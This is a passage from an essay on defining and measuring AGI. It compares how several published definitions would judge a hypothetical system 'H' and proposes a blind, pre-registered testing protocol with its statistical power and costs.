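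A threshold needs a rule for combining scores. H scores 99% on the games and 40% on the projects, so its arithmetic mean is 69.5% and its geometric mean is 63%. If AGI requires 65%, H passes by the arithmetic mean but fails by the geometric mean. It also fails if it has to reach 65% on each test.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the threshold. Clients might accept 52 of H's projects because they are good enough to use, while experts accept only 40. A company selling H would prefer to ask the clients. The judges should have no stake in the result, and ideally shouldn't know which work came from H.

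Finally, both sides need to agree beforehand on what result would refute the claim. Suppose H's supporters expect it to complete at least half of the projects, and it completes only 40. They can say that it needed a better prompt or more time, unless they had agreed that a low score would count against H as submitted. If they had, these excuses would become predictions about the next version of H. Critics need to commit too, or they can respond to a high score by adding a condition, as Greenblatt's critic did in 2024.

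### The verdict on H

The definitions disagree about H even if everyone accepts its two scores and treats the freelance projects as a fair sample of work.

| Definition | Is H AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as people | Unknown | "As efficiently": nobody has measured how much training H would need for the jobs it failed |
| Chollet's rule: no tasks remain that are easy for people but hard for AI | Unknown | "Easy": most people would find the freelance projects hard |
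| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | No | "Most" cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unknown | All ten abilities: the two scores cover few of them |
| OpenAI's charter | No | "Most" economically valuable work |
| Chen and colleagues | Probably yes | The comparison with an individual human |
| Gopnik | No answer | General intelligence doesn't exist |
| Metaculus, strong question | Not yet | The model car |
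| Replaces people in over half of jobs | No | "Over half" |
| Ng | Depends | Which job the judge chooses |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's reported profit test | Unknown | The "ability to generate" about $100 billion |

H's 99% on ARC-AGI-3 does not determine any of these verdicts. H's use of program synthesis hardly matters either, except that Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools in some of their tests. The freelance result matters much more. If H completed 60 projects instead of 40, it would meet the "most" condition in Morris and colleagues' definition and could replace people in over half of jobs. It still might not satisfy OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform people, not just match them.

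One way to avoid these disagreements is to make a narrower claim. Todd describes several milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including an "Automated Coder" that could replace all the software engineers at a company developing AGI. He also suggests counting AI research as automated when the company's progress would slow more if it stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. The comparison is clear, but companies are unlikely to test it directly because they would have to fire their researchers.

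### A sample protocol

The following protocol tests the claim that H can do most remote work at least as well as a typical professional. It uses Ng's secret, multi-day tasks but adds a random sample and a rule for deciding the result.

1. The developer hands over H, including its model, harness, prompts and tools. After that, nobody may change it. H can still write programs and notes during a task, but the organisers delete them before the next one.
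2. The organisers publish a list of occupations that people can do entirely by computer. They draw 100 at random, giving each occupation a chance in proportion to the number of people who work in it. A large occupation may come up more than once, with a different task each time.
3. For each draw, an experienced worker designs a three-day task that includes training and feedback. Each task also contains something new, such as the tax rules of an imaginary country, so that H can't rely entirely on what it already knows.
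4. H and three professionals do the task with the same instructions. Each submits one final version. H may spend no more on computing than a professional would earn, and it can't hire people or use other AI systems. The professionals can't use AI.
5. Three judges from the occupation, with no financial stake in the result, rank the work without knowing who did it. H passes the task if at least two judges rank it above at least two of the three professionals.
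6. If H passes 60 or more tasks, the claim stands. If it passes 40 or fewer, the claim is refuted. Anything in between leaves the question undecided.

The gap in the last step allows for luck. If H could do exactly half of such tasks, it would have about a 3% chance of reaching 60 and the same chance of scoring 40 or below.

But 100 tasks are too few to test a system like H reliably. If its true success rate were 40%, the test would refute the claim only about 54% of the time and would nearly always be inconclusive otherwise. With 400 tasks and cut-offs at 180 and 220, the test would refute the claim about 98% of the time.

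This test would be expensive. If designing a task takes five days and judging it takes each judge one day, 100 tasks require 1,700 days of skilled work, including the time of the professionals who compete with H. At $400 a day, that is $680,000 before computing costs, and 400 tasks would cost over $2.7 million. The organisers would also need new tasks for each test, because developers could train on the old ones.

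People could still dispute the sample. Drawing occupations by number of workers gives a lot of weight to routine office jobs, so a critic might want to weight occupations by pay instead. Others would object that the list leaves out nurses and plumbers. The organisers can settle these questions before the test, but not everyone will agree with their choices.

Three days is also too short to show whether H could run a project for a year, and judges might recognise H's work by its style. Freezing a commercial system is difficult too, since its developer may not want to hand over the model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers instead, the organisers have to trust the developer not to change it or look at the tasks. The developer may well release a better version of H before the judges finish, and the result would apply only to the old one.
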